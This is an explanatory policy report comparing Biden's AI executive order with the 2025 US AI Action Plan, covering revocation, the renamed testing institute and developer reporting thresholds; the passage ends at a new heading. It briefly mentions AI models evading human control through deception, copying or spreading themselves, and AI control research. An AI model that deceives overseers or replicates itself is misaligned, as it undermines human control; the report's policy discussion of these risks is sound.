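# Continuity and Break between Biden-Era AI Policy and the 2025 US AI Action Plan

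## The Biden order, its revocation and the 2025 plan

Federal policy on artificial intelligence (AI) in the United States rests mostly on documents from presidents and their staff, and much less on laws. President Joe Biden's main document was Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 (the Biden order), which gave AI-related tasks to agencies across the government and placed a few duties on the companies that build the most powerful models. President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. On 23 July 2025, the White House published "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan" (the plan), which recommends actions to federal agencies.

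Trump's advisers presented the plan as a reversal. In the introduction to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), they refer to "the Biden Administration's dangerous actions". But the plan also makes recommendations on testing advanced models for national-security risks, technical standards and biosecurity, all fields in which Biden had set agencies to work. Analysts have since disagreed about how much of the policy changed and how much was only renamed. The answer depends partly on the type of document that contained each policy, because some types are much easier to undo than others.

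### Orders, statutes, memoranda and plans

An executive order is a signed instruction from the president to federal agencies. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021) explains that the Constitution does not mention such orders and that no statute gives the president a general power to issue them. American law nevertheless accepts the power as inherent in the office. A valid order has the force of law until Congress, a court or a president removes it, according to *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (Congressional Research Service). Most orders affect private companies only through what agencies then do. A president can place a duty on a company directly only if an existing law allows it. To require reports from AI developers, Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence.

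A president can issue an executive order alone, and a later president can revoke it the same way. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of an order that Bill Clinton signed in 1993, George W. Bush revoked in 2001 and Barack Obama replaced in 2009 with one of his own. Ben Wilhelm, an analyst at the same service, quotes a Bush adviser who said of another order that future presidents would "have to repeal or live with" it.

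A president cannot revoke a law passed by Congress. The main such law on AI is the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which became law in January 2021. In it, Congress directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency, to write the AI Risk Management Framework, according to *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a House Science, Space, and Technology Committee briefing paper for a hearing. The framework is a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. NIST published it in January 2023, nine months before Biden signed his order, so its legal basis never depended on that order.

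The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issues memoranda that bind federal agencies. Biden's OMB wrote two on AI: M-24-10, on how agencies use the technology, and M-24-18, on how they buy it. Such memoranda affect companies through the terms of government contracts. A memorandum does not automatically lapse when the order behind it is revoked. Just after the revocation, the law firm Wiley advised clients in *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* to watch whether OMB would withdraw or update its guidance.

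Presidents also sign national security memoranda, which direct the defence and intelligence agencies, and Biden signed one on AI in October 2024. Unless a statute says otherwise, no general rule requires a president to use a particular type of directive for a given purpose, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders*.

A policy plan has the least legal force of these documents. It sets out what the White House would like agencies to do, and an agency head who ignores it risks displeasing the president but breaks no rule.

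### What the Biden order contained

The order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), fills 36 pages of the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Its main parts follow the eight principles Biden set out at the start: safety and security, innovation and competition, support for workers, equity and civil rights, consumer protection, privacy, the government's own use of AI, and cooperation with other countries. *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), an entry in AGORA, a public database of AI laws and policies, classifies the order as applying mainly to the government. Five elements of the order matter most for the comparison with the plan.

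- **Developer reporting.** Companies had to tell the government about their most powerful models, including the results of red-teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to make a model behave dangerously in order to find its weaknesses.
- **Standards.** NIST had 270 days to write guidelines for safe AI development, including a supplement to its Risk Management Framework for generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content), and to start work on benchmarks for harmful capabilities.
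- **Biosecurity.** Agencies were to reduce the risk that AI would help someone make a biological weapon, partly through checks on orders for synthetic DNA.
- **Civil rights.** Agencies were to act against discrimination by AI systems in areas such as hiring, housing and healthcare.
- **Government use.** OMB was to write rules for agencies that buy or run AI.

Much of the safety work depended on a new legal term, the "dual-use foundation model". It covered models that were trained on broad data, generally without human labelling, had at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and could serve many purposes. They also had to perform very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify to do so. The definition included three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts obtain chemical, biological, radiological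 or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model with safety filters still counted if it was dangerous without them.

The order also covered equity and labour. Biden wrote that AI policy must be consistent with "advancing equity and civil rights", and that workers needed "a seat at the table, including through collective bargaining". Because the order combined weapons testing with social policy that Republican opponents rejected, revoking it meant dropping both.

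### Revocation and review

Trump revoked the Biden order through Executive Order 14148, which cancelled 78 Biden orders and memoranda, according to his later *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, published by the White House. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists the AI order as item (ggg), between an order on Covid-19 vaccination rules for federal workers and one on sanctions over the West Bank. Trump justified the whole list by citing diversity programmes, border policy and climate rules, without mentioning AI.

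Trump also ordered two reviews. The directors of the Domestic Policy Council and the National Economic Council, which coordinate policy inside the White House, had to examine everything agencies had done under the cancelled orders and rescind, replace or amend it "as appropriate". The national security adviser had 45 days to recommend which of Biden's national security memoranda to rescind. The order left intact any authority agencies hold by law.

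Revoking an executive order can have only a partial effect. The Biden order had, among other things, amended a 2015 order that declared a national emergency over malicious cyber activity. In a letter to the Speaker of the House on 17 March 2025, Trump confirmed that the AI order had been revoked and that the emergency "remains in effect".

Three days after the mass revocation, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, the first of his second term devoted to AI. He wrote in its opening section that it "revokes certain existing AI policies and directives", but the operative text of *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) cancels no policy by name. Instead, it orders a second, more specific review. Trump's science adviser, his special adviser for AI and crypto, and his national security adviser had to review all "policies, directives, regulations,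 orders, and other actions" taken under the Biden order and identify any that were inconsistent with the new policy or stood in its way. Agency heads then had to suspend, revise or rescind those, as far as the law allowed, and grant exemptions in the meantime. OMB had 60 days to revise its two memoranda.

The reviewers tested existing actions against Trump's new policy, which he defined as sustaining "America's global AI dominance" in order to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Under that wording, an official who wanted to end a programme on discrimination could readily find a conflict, but officials could also plausibly argue that testing models for their usefulness to weapon-makers or hackers served the policy. Any action the reviewers did not flag stayed in place without renewal. Trump did not require the reviewers to publish their findings, so outsiders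 have had to infer the results from what agencies did afterwards.

Trump remained harshly critical of the Biden order. In December 2025 he signed another order, on a national framework for AI law, in which he described Biden's as an "attempt to paralyze this industry" (*Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Federal Register, 2025).

### The plan and the three orders signed with it

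Executive Order 14179 also gave the same three advisers 180 days to write an action plan. Three officials signed it: Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP); David Sacks, special adviser for AI and crypto; and Marco Rubio, secretary of state and acting national security adviser. According to the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee, OSTP led the drafting and drew on more than 10,000 public comments. Dean Ball worked on the text, and his article *America's AI Action Plan* in the newsletter Hyperdimensional describes months of collaboration across the government and a deliberate choice to rely on "the tools we have in front of us now".

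The plan has three parts, which its authors call pillars, with 30 headings between them.

1. *Accelerate AI Innovation* is the longest, with 15 headings. It covers the removal of regulations, a demand that AI systems be free of ideological bias, support for models that anyone can download and modify, worker training, and faster adoption in government and the military. It also contains headings on an "AI evaluations ecosystem" and on research into how AI models work and how people can control them.
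2. *Build American AI Infrastructure* has eight headings, mainly on permits for data centres, the electricity grid, chip factories and cybersecurity.
3. *Lead in International AI Diplomacy and Security* has seven. They deal with exports of American AI to allies, controls on chip sales to rivals and Chinese influence in international bodies, and then, at the end, with government evaluation of national-security risks in frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) and with biosecurity.

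The plan lists "Recommended Policy Actions" under each heading, usually with a named agency in the lead. Good Morning America's *Trump administration's new artificial intelligence plan focuses on deregulation, beating China* (2025) put the total at "over 90"; a count of the separate items gives 103. Rubin, Damle and colleagues at the law firm Latham & Watkins point out that the plan does not formally bind agencies or companies. *Trump's Plan for AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), makes the same point and adds that the plan relies only on powers the federal government already had.

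Trump gave some of the recommendations legal force on the day of publication through three executive orders. Executive Order 14318 speeds up permits for large data centres, including those that draw more than 100 megawatts. Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", allows agencies to buy only language models that meet principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Executive Order 14320 creates a programme to promote exports of American chips, cloud services and models. None of the orders covers testing models for dangerous capabilities. That part of the plan remained a recommendation, and its progress depended on whether the agencies named in it had the staff, money and inclination to act.

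### What revocation leaves standing

Revoking Biden's order freed agencies from its remaining deadlines and ended the presidential mandate for continuing tasks, such as collecting reports from developers. It did not by itself undo work that agencies had already finished. A NIST guideline stays published and available to companies until NIST withdraws it. An agreement between an agency and a company continues under its own terms. An office that a cabinet secretary set up under the department's own powers keeps its staff and budget until the secretary closes it or its funding ends.

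The government's AI testing institute, which the Commerce Department set up inside NIST in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, was in this position. The law firm Winston & Strawn wrote in *Assessing the Impact of President Trump's Rescinding of Biden's 2023 Executive Order* that it was unclear whether the institute would keep its funding and how much of the agencies' other work Trump's officials would undo. The National Law Review's *The Impact of AI Executive Order's Revocation Remains Uncertain* described the same uncertainty about the many projects that agencies and companies had already begun.

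Other Biden documents were separate from the revoked order. MeriTalk's *Trump Ends Biden-Era AI Executive Order* reported that his national security memorandum of October 2024 had made the institute the industry's main contact point in government. The institute's mandate therefore did not depend on the revoked order alone. Biden had also signed Executive Order 14141, on AI infrastructure, six days before he left office. Trump did not revoke it on his first day, and it remained in force until he revoked it in his data-centre order of 23 July 2025, according to the legal notes in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*.

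The dispute over continuity comes from this gap. The two presidents' orders show a clean break on 20 January 2025, but a particular office or guideline may have carried on past that date, sometimes under a new name or with less to do. Both observations can be accurate, and only the history of each instrument shows which one describes it better.

### Timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs Executive Order 14110. |
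| November 2023 | The Commerce Department announces the AI Safety Institute at NIST. |
| March 2024 | OMB issues memorandum M-24-10 on agencies' use of AI. |
| October 2024 | OMB releases memorandum M-24-18 on AI purchases; Biden signs the national security memorandum on AI. |
| 14 January 2025 | Biden signs Executive Order 14141 on AI infrastructure. |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump takes office and revokes the Biden order through Executive Order 14148. |
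| 23 January 2025 | Trump signs Executive Order 14179, which starts the review and calls for the plan. |
| April 2025 | OMB replaces its two Biden-era memoranda on AI. |
| June 2025 | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renames the testing institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. |
| 23 July 2025 | The White House publishes the plan; Trump signs Executive Orders 14318, 14319 and 14320. |
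| December 2025 | Trump signs an order on a national framework for AI law. |
| 14 January 2026 | Kratsios testifies before a House subcommittee on how agencies are carrying out the plan. |
| June 2026 | Trump signs an order on "covered frontier models", those whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. |
| Autumn 2026 | The testing institute becomes the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. |

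## How analysts compared the two policies

Within about a week of the White House publishing the plan, reporters, law firms and think tanks had compared it with the Biden order. Some saw Biden's programme under new names, others saw a reversal, and several saw a mix of the two. Agencies had hardly begun to act on the plan, so these first comparisons rest mostly on the two texts and on what each author chose to look for in them.

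### Where analysts found continuity

In *On AI security risks, US plan shows overlap between Trump, Biden*, Whitford (2025), a reporter for the regulatory news service MLex, found some continuity between the two policies, especially in the study and testing of advanced models. Trump had presented the plan as a sharp contrast to the "woke" Biden and his "crazy rules".

Lawyers at the firm Steptoe came to a similar view by looking at the plan's vocabulary. They noted that the phrase "AI safety" never appears in it, and that Vice President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that he had not come to talk about AI safety. But the plan covers topics that AI safety specialists would recognise, including interpretability (research into why a model produces a given output), AI control (methods of keeping a system within limits that people set), model evaluation, and the danger that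 AI will help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapon. The lawyers concluded that Trump's officials do worry about a range of safety problems but prefer to discuss them as national security issues.

Shared topics are fairly weak evidence of continuity, though, because two governments can want the same research for different reasons, as with interpretability. *Noteworthy* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reproduces much of the plan with comments by the center's staff. In the plan, Trump's advisers justify interpretability research by saying that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence, and that a breakthrough would let the United States use AI more fully there. Biden's order had included the danger of a model evading human control in its legal definition of the models it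 covered. The same laboratory work might serve both Biden's aim of identifying dangerous systems and the advisers' aim of dependable ones for the military.

The Diplomat's *In Some Ways, Trump’s New AI Action Plan Actually Looks Familiar* (2025) makes a much broader case, centred on industrial policy. Both presidents treated AI as a strategic asset and encouraged investment in data centres and government computing. Trump's advisers kept the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a National Science Foundation pilot programme that gives researchers access to computing power, while Trump was cutting the foundation's funds. They also asked for stricter enforcement of export controls on AI chips, even though the administration had just allowed Nvidia to sell its H20 chip to China. Biden went further than Trump on one point by telling agencies to favour American-made AI tools when buying.

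The same article acknowledges a break on risk, noting that Trump dropped the requirement that developers of large models test them and report the results, along with Biden's support for clean energy and emphasis on civil rights. It misidentifies the order that revoked the Biden order as Executive Order 14179 instead of 14148. It also wrongly credits the Biden order with the policy of building AI infrastructure on federal land, which Biden set out in a separate order, 14141.

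The second error affects the argument, because Trump revoked that separate order on the day he published the plan. The plan keeps a weaker version of the idea, recommending that the government open federal land to data centres. Dean Ball, who drafted the plan, told an interviewer in Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan* that he was glad the White House had turned the volume on that policy down to 10%. He did not think a shortage of land was holding construction back.

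In a set of comments from the Atlantic Council, another think tank, Graham Brookie saw continuity from Trump's first term through Biden's to the plan in infrastructure investment, chip manufacturing and competition with foreign rivals. He placed the main divergence in "governance and guardrails". His colleague Trey Herr named two Biden priorities that he thought the plan had rebranded and relaunched: the CHIPS Act, which subsidises chip factories, and Secure by Design, a campaign to make software companies build security into their products.

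Brookie's longer view points to a weakness in the case for continuity, because much of what Trump and Biden shared was older than Biden's presidency. Controls on advanced chips go back to Trump's first term, according to Just Security's *Assessing the Trump Administration’s AI Action Plan*. NAIRR dates to a 2020 bill and has had support from both parties since, according to Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS. Because Biden had also inherited these policies, Trump's decision to keep them is good evidence that American AI policy is stable, but it does little to show that he adopted Biden's version of it.

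Approval from the other party is even weaker evidence of continuity. *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), places many of the provisions in an emerging bipartisan consensus, but it predicts that the rules on state funding and on "objective" models will deepen partisan divides. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) argues that guarding against AI-assisted weapons ought to be a bipartisan priority. In the podcast episode *Dean W. Ball on America's AI Action Plan*, the host of The Cognitive Revolution reports that Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had endorsed the plan. Sullivan may well have liked it because it resembled his own work, but he could equally have liked something new in it.

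### Where analysts found a break

In the plan, Trump's advisers say the Biden order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". They also credit OMB with reducing the "onerous rules" Biden had imposed on agencies' use of AI. Their objection to the order is to regulations it might have led to. They do not criticize government testing of models in that passage, and they later recommend it.

Some allies of the administration welcomed the break. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Reacting to the AI Action Plan* (2025) calls the plan "a breath of fresh air" compared with the Biden order and the European Union's AI Act. It identifies three reversals. Agencies would have to search all their existing rules for obstacles to AI. The government would encourage open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, whereas the paper describes Biden as hostile to them. Agencies would also have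 to give language models, as far as practicable, to every employee who could use them, so a cautious official would now have to explain a refusal.

The foundation had reasons to see the plan as a fresh start. It had sent the White House recommendations and found many of them in the plan. Ball, a former fellow, returned to the foundation in August 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Dean Ball Departs OSTP, Returns to FAI*. The foundation's one concession to continuity therefore deserves some weight. It describes the plan as "reaffirming" the testing institute's role in evaluating frontier models for national-security risks, and an author who wanted to show a clean break had little reason to choose that word.

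Law firms, writing for clients who needed to know what had changed, mostly stressed what had been dropped. *Winning the Race* (2025), by lawyers at Squire Patton Boggs in the National Law Review, contrasts Biden's focus on risk mitigation, civil rights protections, equity and the oversight of advanced models under the Defense Production Act with Trump's emphasis on deregulation, infrastructure and global competitiveness. It calls the change a "significant shift", but adds that some national-security and model-evaluation functions "remain active", particularly at the testing institute. Bracewell's *Balancing Innovation and Oversight* finds "notably divergent approaches" to regulation. The journalist Iyer (2025), in *Reactions to the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan*, sees a sharp departure from a policy more focused on safety.

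Several scholars in Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan* (2025) also found a break, each citing different evidence. Nicol Turner Lee saw a "stark contrast" in the treatment of bias. Biden wanted agencies to weed out discrimination by AI systems, whereas Trump's advisers asked NIST to delete references to diversity, misinformation and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework. She also predicted that NIST's work on such risks would end, which is more than the plan requires, since a revised framework would still cover other risks.

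Raj Korpan considered budgets as well as the plan's text. He saw a shift away from "safe, accountable AI", and he pointed out that the administration had cancelled more than 1,600 National Science Foundation grants while assigning the foundation a large share of the plan's research. Stephanie Pell doubted that agencies could recruit leading researchers to evaluate AI systems, as the plan asks, after the administration's mass dismissals of federal workers. Both arguments are important for continuity because a government can formally keep a programme but lose the people who ran it.

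Nobody in this debate claims continuity on civil rights. The Diplomat, which makes the broadest case for continuity, lists civil rights among the losses. Turner Lee and the Squire Patton Boggs lawyers treat that loss as central. The analysts disagree about how much it should count in judging the policy as a whole.

### Subjects that analysts scored both ways

Analysts disagreed about whether the plan continued Biden's policy on chip exports. The Diplomat saw continuity in its call for stricter enforcement, including features that would let officials verify where an advanced chip is. Janet Egan of CNAS saw a break. She wrote that Biden's policy relied heavily on restriction and culminated in the AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025, a set of rules on worldwide access to computing power that angered allies. Trump rescinded it, announced large AI deals with Gulf states and made the export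 of American AI systems a main aim of the plan. Steptoe's lawyers, who found continuity on safety, agreed with Egan that this was a departure. Both readings are defensible because the Diplomat article focused mainly on chips bound for China, while Egan focused on sales to other countries.

Open-weight models are a less convincing example of reversal than the Foundation for American Innovation suggested. Caleb Withers of CNAS pointed to a 2024 report in which an agency of Biden's Commerce Department acknowledged the benefits of such models but found too little evidence to determine whether restrictions on them would ever be appropriate. Withers noted that the plan arguably leaves that question open too. Trump's advisers wanted to promote these models much more actively than Biden had, largely because Chinese developers had taken the lead in them, but Biden had not banned open-weight models.

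Sam Howell of CNAS saw a shift in which workers AI policy focused on. Biden's programmes mostly trained the engineers and technicians who build models and run chip factories, while Trump's advisers gave more attention to workers who would use AI. Howell thought the shift was sensible because AI had spread beyond the laboratories, but she also thought the earlier approach was still necessary and saw the new policy as an addition to it.

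Two comparisons of the policies as a whole found both continuity and change. One, in Just Security, an online journal of law and national security, found a "sharp rhetorical break" but shared efforts to help AI companies grow, bring AI into government and reform permits for data centres. It found that the policies diverged in the 2025 plan's preference for innovation over guardrails, its attack on "ideological bias" in models, and its proposal to withhold AI funds from states with burdensome AI laws. It also noted that the plan avoids the word "safety" but discusses the misuse of powerful models at some length.

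*Inside Trump's Ambitious AI Action Plan* (2025), by five researchers at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, describes a move from safeguards and government-wide coordination to a market-driven approach. It finds continuity in evaluating models, opening access to computing power and supporting AI in science. It also points to the lack of a clear federal commitment to protect the public from fraud, discrimination, privacy violations and child sexual exploitation involving AI.

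The Stanford researchers also found that about a third of the plan's 103 actions lack a named lead agency, that none has a timetable, and that the plan leaves unclear whether new funding will follow. Biden had given agencies deadlines, so officials were less accountable in 2025 even where the two documents address the same issues. Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) nevertheless found publicly verifiable progress on a majority of the recommendations by 27 August 2026.

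### What the plan's drafter said

Ball led the drafting of the plan as an adviser at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and left within three weeks of its publication. In the interview with Statecraft, he called the plan "a replacement for the Biden executive order", though more of a report than an order. He said it contains no "shalls" and called it a "should" document. Under each objective, his team listed a few steps agencies could take at once, without new laws or budgets.

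Ball's account of the drafting helps to explain why so much of the old work survived. By late April 2025 he had a text that was roughly three-quarters of the final version, and he then spent two and a half months negotiating it with the agencies. The talks amounted to between 20 and 40 parallel negotiations, and each agency saw mainly the groups of recommendations that concerned it. On *Scaling Laws*, a podcast from the legal website Lawfare, Ball says that his team narrowed some items to fit the staff and money available, and that the plan does not call for moving agency budgets around (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Ball, 2025). Some items that outsiders might expect to be contentious were easy because the agency concerned already cared about them.

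A plan that asks for no new law or money can only direct existing staff, and their agencies had worked on tasks from the Biden order for more than a year before Trump revoked it. Ball does not draw this conclusion, but it follows fairly naturally that any adviser working under those limits would have recommended a good deal of existing work, whatever he thought of Biden.

Ball also suggested why national security became the common ground. He told Lawfare's hosts that officials fall back on competition with China when they can agree on little else about AI, and he thought Democrats had done the same. Ball is not a neutral source, since he wrote the plan and clearly likes it. But he had no obvious reason to make this point, because it makes the plan's main theme look partly like a compromise.

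### Four questions behind one word

Analysts agree on most of the facts but reach opposite verdicts, mainly because they use "continuity" to mean different things. Separating four questions helps clarify the disagreement.

1. **Wording.** Do the two documents name the same risks and tasks?
2. **Legal force.** Do they bind the same people to the same degree?
3. **Bodies and work.** Do the same offices go on doing the same job?
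4. **Purpose.** Does the government want the same result from that job?

A single policy can show continuity in one respect and a break in another. A president can copy a predecessor's wording into a document that isn't binding. He can also keep an office and its staff but change what he wants from them, which someone comparing the two texts might not notice.

| Comparison | Verdict | Main evidence | Question it mostly answers |
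|---|---|---|---|
| Whitford | Continuity | Study and testing of advanced models | Wording |
| Steptoe | Continuity on safety, departure on exports | Safety topics under a national-security label | Wording |
| The Diplomat | Mostly continuity | Industrial policy, research computing, chip controls | Bodies and work |
| Just Security | Mixed | Shared economic aims, different attitude to guardrails | Purpose |
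| Stanford HAI | Mixed | Evaluation work, missing deadlines and lead agencies | Bodies and work, legal force |
| Foundation for American Innovation | Break, welcomed | Deregulation, open models, faster government use | Purpose |
| National Law Review | Break | Loss of civil-rights aims and compulsory oversight | Purpose, legal force |
| Brookings (Turner Lee) | Break | Treatment of bias and discrimination | Purpose |

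Analysts focus least on legal force, although it is the easiest of the four points of comparison to settle, since anyone can check whether a document binds a company. They focus most on purpose, which is the hardest to settle because officials rarely have a single aim and may not state the one that motivates them.

### One recommendation, four answers

As evidence of continuity, analysts most often cite the plan's recommendation that the testing institute lead evaluations of frontier models for national-security risks. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) a few weeks before the plan appeared.

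The Action Plan's wording is close to Biden's. Steptoe's lawyers quote the passage in which the plan asks CAISI to develop evaluations of AI dangers with national security agencies and research institutions. The main dangers are weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, both of which Biden named in his definition of a dual-use foundation model. His third example, a model that evades human control through deception, is missing from the plan's list of dangers to evaluate, although elsewhere the plan recommends research on AI control. The plan also adds recommendations that CAISI test Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, and that the government look for malign foreign influence in foreign AI systems that Americans use.

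Biden's order and the 2025 plan differ in legal force in two ways. Biden instructed agencies to act, while Trump's advisers only recommend. Biden also required developers to report the results of their own red-teaming, and the plan has no equivalent. Under both presidents, the government's AI institute, now called CAISI, could test a model only if the developer agreed. Steptoe's lawyers point out that CAISI cannot issue regulations, and the Biden order gave its predecessor no power to demand a model either. *Trump's surprisingly OK AI Action Plan*, from the AI policy newsletter Transformer, points out that an "evaluations ecosystem" is of little use unless companies evaluate their models, which nothing obliges them to do.

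CAISI is the same office under another name, and its work carried on. Goldman (2026), in *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*, reported that by May 2026 CAISI had announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI to test some models before release. CAISI put its total at more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. The total shows that testing continued, but not whether the institute did more or less than before, because it does not separate evaluations under Biden from those under Trump or indicate how thorough each one was. The plan also assigns related work to CAISI's parent agency, NIST. According to CSET, NIST would write guidelines for agencies that run their own evaluations and would convene its AI Consortium, a group of outside organisations, to develop better methods of measurement.

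The evidence is mixed on whether the institute's purpose changed. Tech Policy Press' *From Safety to Security* gives the fullest argument for a break. It describes the old institute as reflecting what safety advocates wanted, with tasks such as developing common metrics for frontier models and working with other countries to reduce risk. It sees in the new mission a shift towards "accelerationism", the view that government should help AI develop faster, and links this shift to OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The best evidence for a break is Lutnick's statement, in which he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised, "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards."

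But Lutnick kept national-security testing, so he cannot have meant that he would end it. Officials under both presidents wanted to know whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network before the public had access to it, but under Trump the institute also had to help American companies compete and expose the faults of Chinese models. Goldman found the same pattern in 2026, when Trump officials justified testing by citing immediate security threats and said less about ethics or existential danger than Biden's officials had.

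The difference could affect how test results are used. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Goldman that she feared evaluations would become "another political tool" for the administration. A test of whether a model helps with nerve agents leaves fairly little room for political use, but a test of whether it repeats a rival government's talking points leaves much more, because the tester has to decide what counts as a talking point.

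### Testing the two cases

Officials' actions are the best evidence for continuity. They kept the institute, which tested unreleased models, and by May 2026 the White House was considering an executive order on how developers should have their most advanced models evaluated before release. Goldman concluded that Trump's team was close to adopting many of the policies it had come into office to oppose.

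Critics can answer that this was a return to Biden's approach rather than a continuation of it. Officials had changed their minds after Anthropic, a leading AI developer, built Mythos, a model that could find and exploit weaknesses in software. Chowdhury called the change "a 180". If alarm over a single model produced the policy, Biden's example may have had little to do with it.

That answer is fair for the proposed order, which went well beyond the plan, but it works less well for the testing. Trump's advisers had recommended national-security evaluations in July 2025, about nine months before the alarm over Mythos, and the institute that officials turned to in 2026 already had an established role. If Lutnick had closed it in 2025, they would have had to start by hiring people. Mythos explains why senior officials became interested in testing, but they could act quickly because the institute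 had survived.

Analysts who see a break can accept that testing continued. They argue that it was easy to keep because it required only what companies had already agreed to. Biden's reporting requirement was the part of the policy that legally bound developers, and Trump removed it without replacing it. The civil-rights work also ended. On this view, analysts who find continuity are looking at the voluntary measures that were left after the main compulsory one was removed.

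The Foundation for American Innovation, a critic of the Biden order and one of the plan's warmest supporters, accepted that leading developers had been good about sharing information with the government voluntarily. It still thought that their ability to omit or delay information "shouldn't even be an option", a position closer to Biden's policy than to Trump's. A defender of the plan might reply that companies were cooperating anyway. How much the government gave up depends on what companies had been reporting before January 2025 and what they have promised to disclose since.

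## What developers must report and what they promise

Before January 2025, Biden's executive order required developers of the largest AI models to report regularly to the federal government. But the Commerce Department surveyed them only once and never finished the rule that would have made reporting routine. Since Trump revoked the order, developers' disclosures have depended mostly on their own promises and the laws of a few states.

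### The duty in section 4.2 of the Biden order

Biden gave the commerce secretary 90 days to impose the reporting duty. Section 4.2 of his order, as printed in the Federal Register, applied to companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" potential dual-use foundation models, so a company could have to report before it had trained anything. It also applied to any company, person or organisation that acquired, built or held a very large computing cluster (a set of machines linked closely enough to train one model together).

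Developers had to keep the government informed about:

- their current and planned training of such models, and how they protected that work against intruders;
- who owned and held each model's weights (its trained parameters, which are enough to run a copy of it), and how the company guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, and what the company had done to make the model safer.

Owners of clusters had to report where the machines were and how much computing power they had.

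Biden wanted the red-team reports to follow testing guidance from NIST. Until NIST wrote it, developers had to report the results of any tests they had run for four dangers: helping non-state groups get biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, using software to influence real or virtual events, and a model copying or spreading itself. A developer that had run no test on biological weapons had no result to report. Section 4.2 made companies disclose their tests but gave Commerce no power to delay or block a release. The Diplomat says developers also had to run tests, which goes a little further than the text.

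Biden cited the Defense Production Act without naming a provision. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* identified section 705 as the likely one, and Commerce later confirmed this in a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024). Section 705 allows the president to obtain information from anyone "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" to administer the act and to study whether American industry can support national defence. Barack Obama had delegated this power in a 2012 order to Commerce, which regularly used it to survey industries that matter to the military.

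Section 4.2 also covered foreign customers of American cloud companies, under a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Biden told Commerce to propose rules requiring cloud providers to report when a foreign person used their machines to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks.

### Where the line fell

Commerce was supposed to define which models and clusters the duty covered. Biden set interim thresholds for computing power, measured in operations (single calculations on whole or decimal numbers).

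| What triggered the duty | Interim threshold |
|---|---|
| Training a general model | More than 10²⁶ operations in total |
| Training a model mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10²³ operations in total |
| Holding a computing cluster | Machines in one data centre, linked at over 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second |

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI models, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. That is a fifth of the general threshold. Epoch estimates that Elon Musk's company xAI used 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 3, or 4.6 times the threshold. Both figures are outside estimates, but a moderate error would not move either model across the threshold.

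A cluster at the reporting threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second would take about 12 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, the general threshold for models. It would reach Epoch's figure for GPT-4 in a little over two days and its figure for Grok 3 in about 53. Actual training takes longer because real clusters run well below their theoretical maximum. The same cluster would pass the biological threshold in about 17 minutes. Biden's staff set that threshold a thousand times lower than the general one, presumably because a fairly small model trained on genetic data could still help someone make a weapon.

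Computing power is only a rough measure of danger. Biden defined a dual-use foundation model by what it could do, but a developer can't know that for certain until the model exists. The developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts, which makes the threshold easy to apply. However, the interim test would miss a dangerous model trained with less computing power.

Few companies were near the reporting thresholds while the duty existed. Soon after Biden signed the order, Bloomberg Law's *Biden’s AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) named OpenAI, Microsoft and Google as examples of companies that would have to report on future models. In September 2024, Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, and that "all or virtually all models in use" fell below the training threshold. The reports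 would therefore have mainly covered plans and hardware. xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, less than a month after the revocation, so the duty ended at about the time released models began to cross the training threshold.

### What Commerce collected

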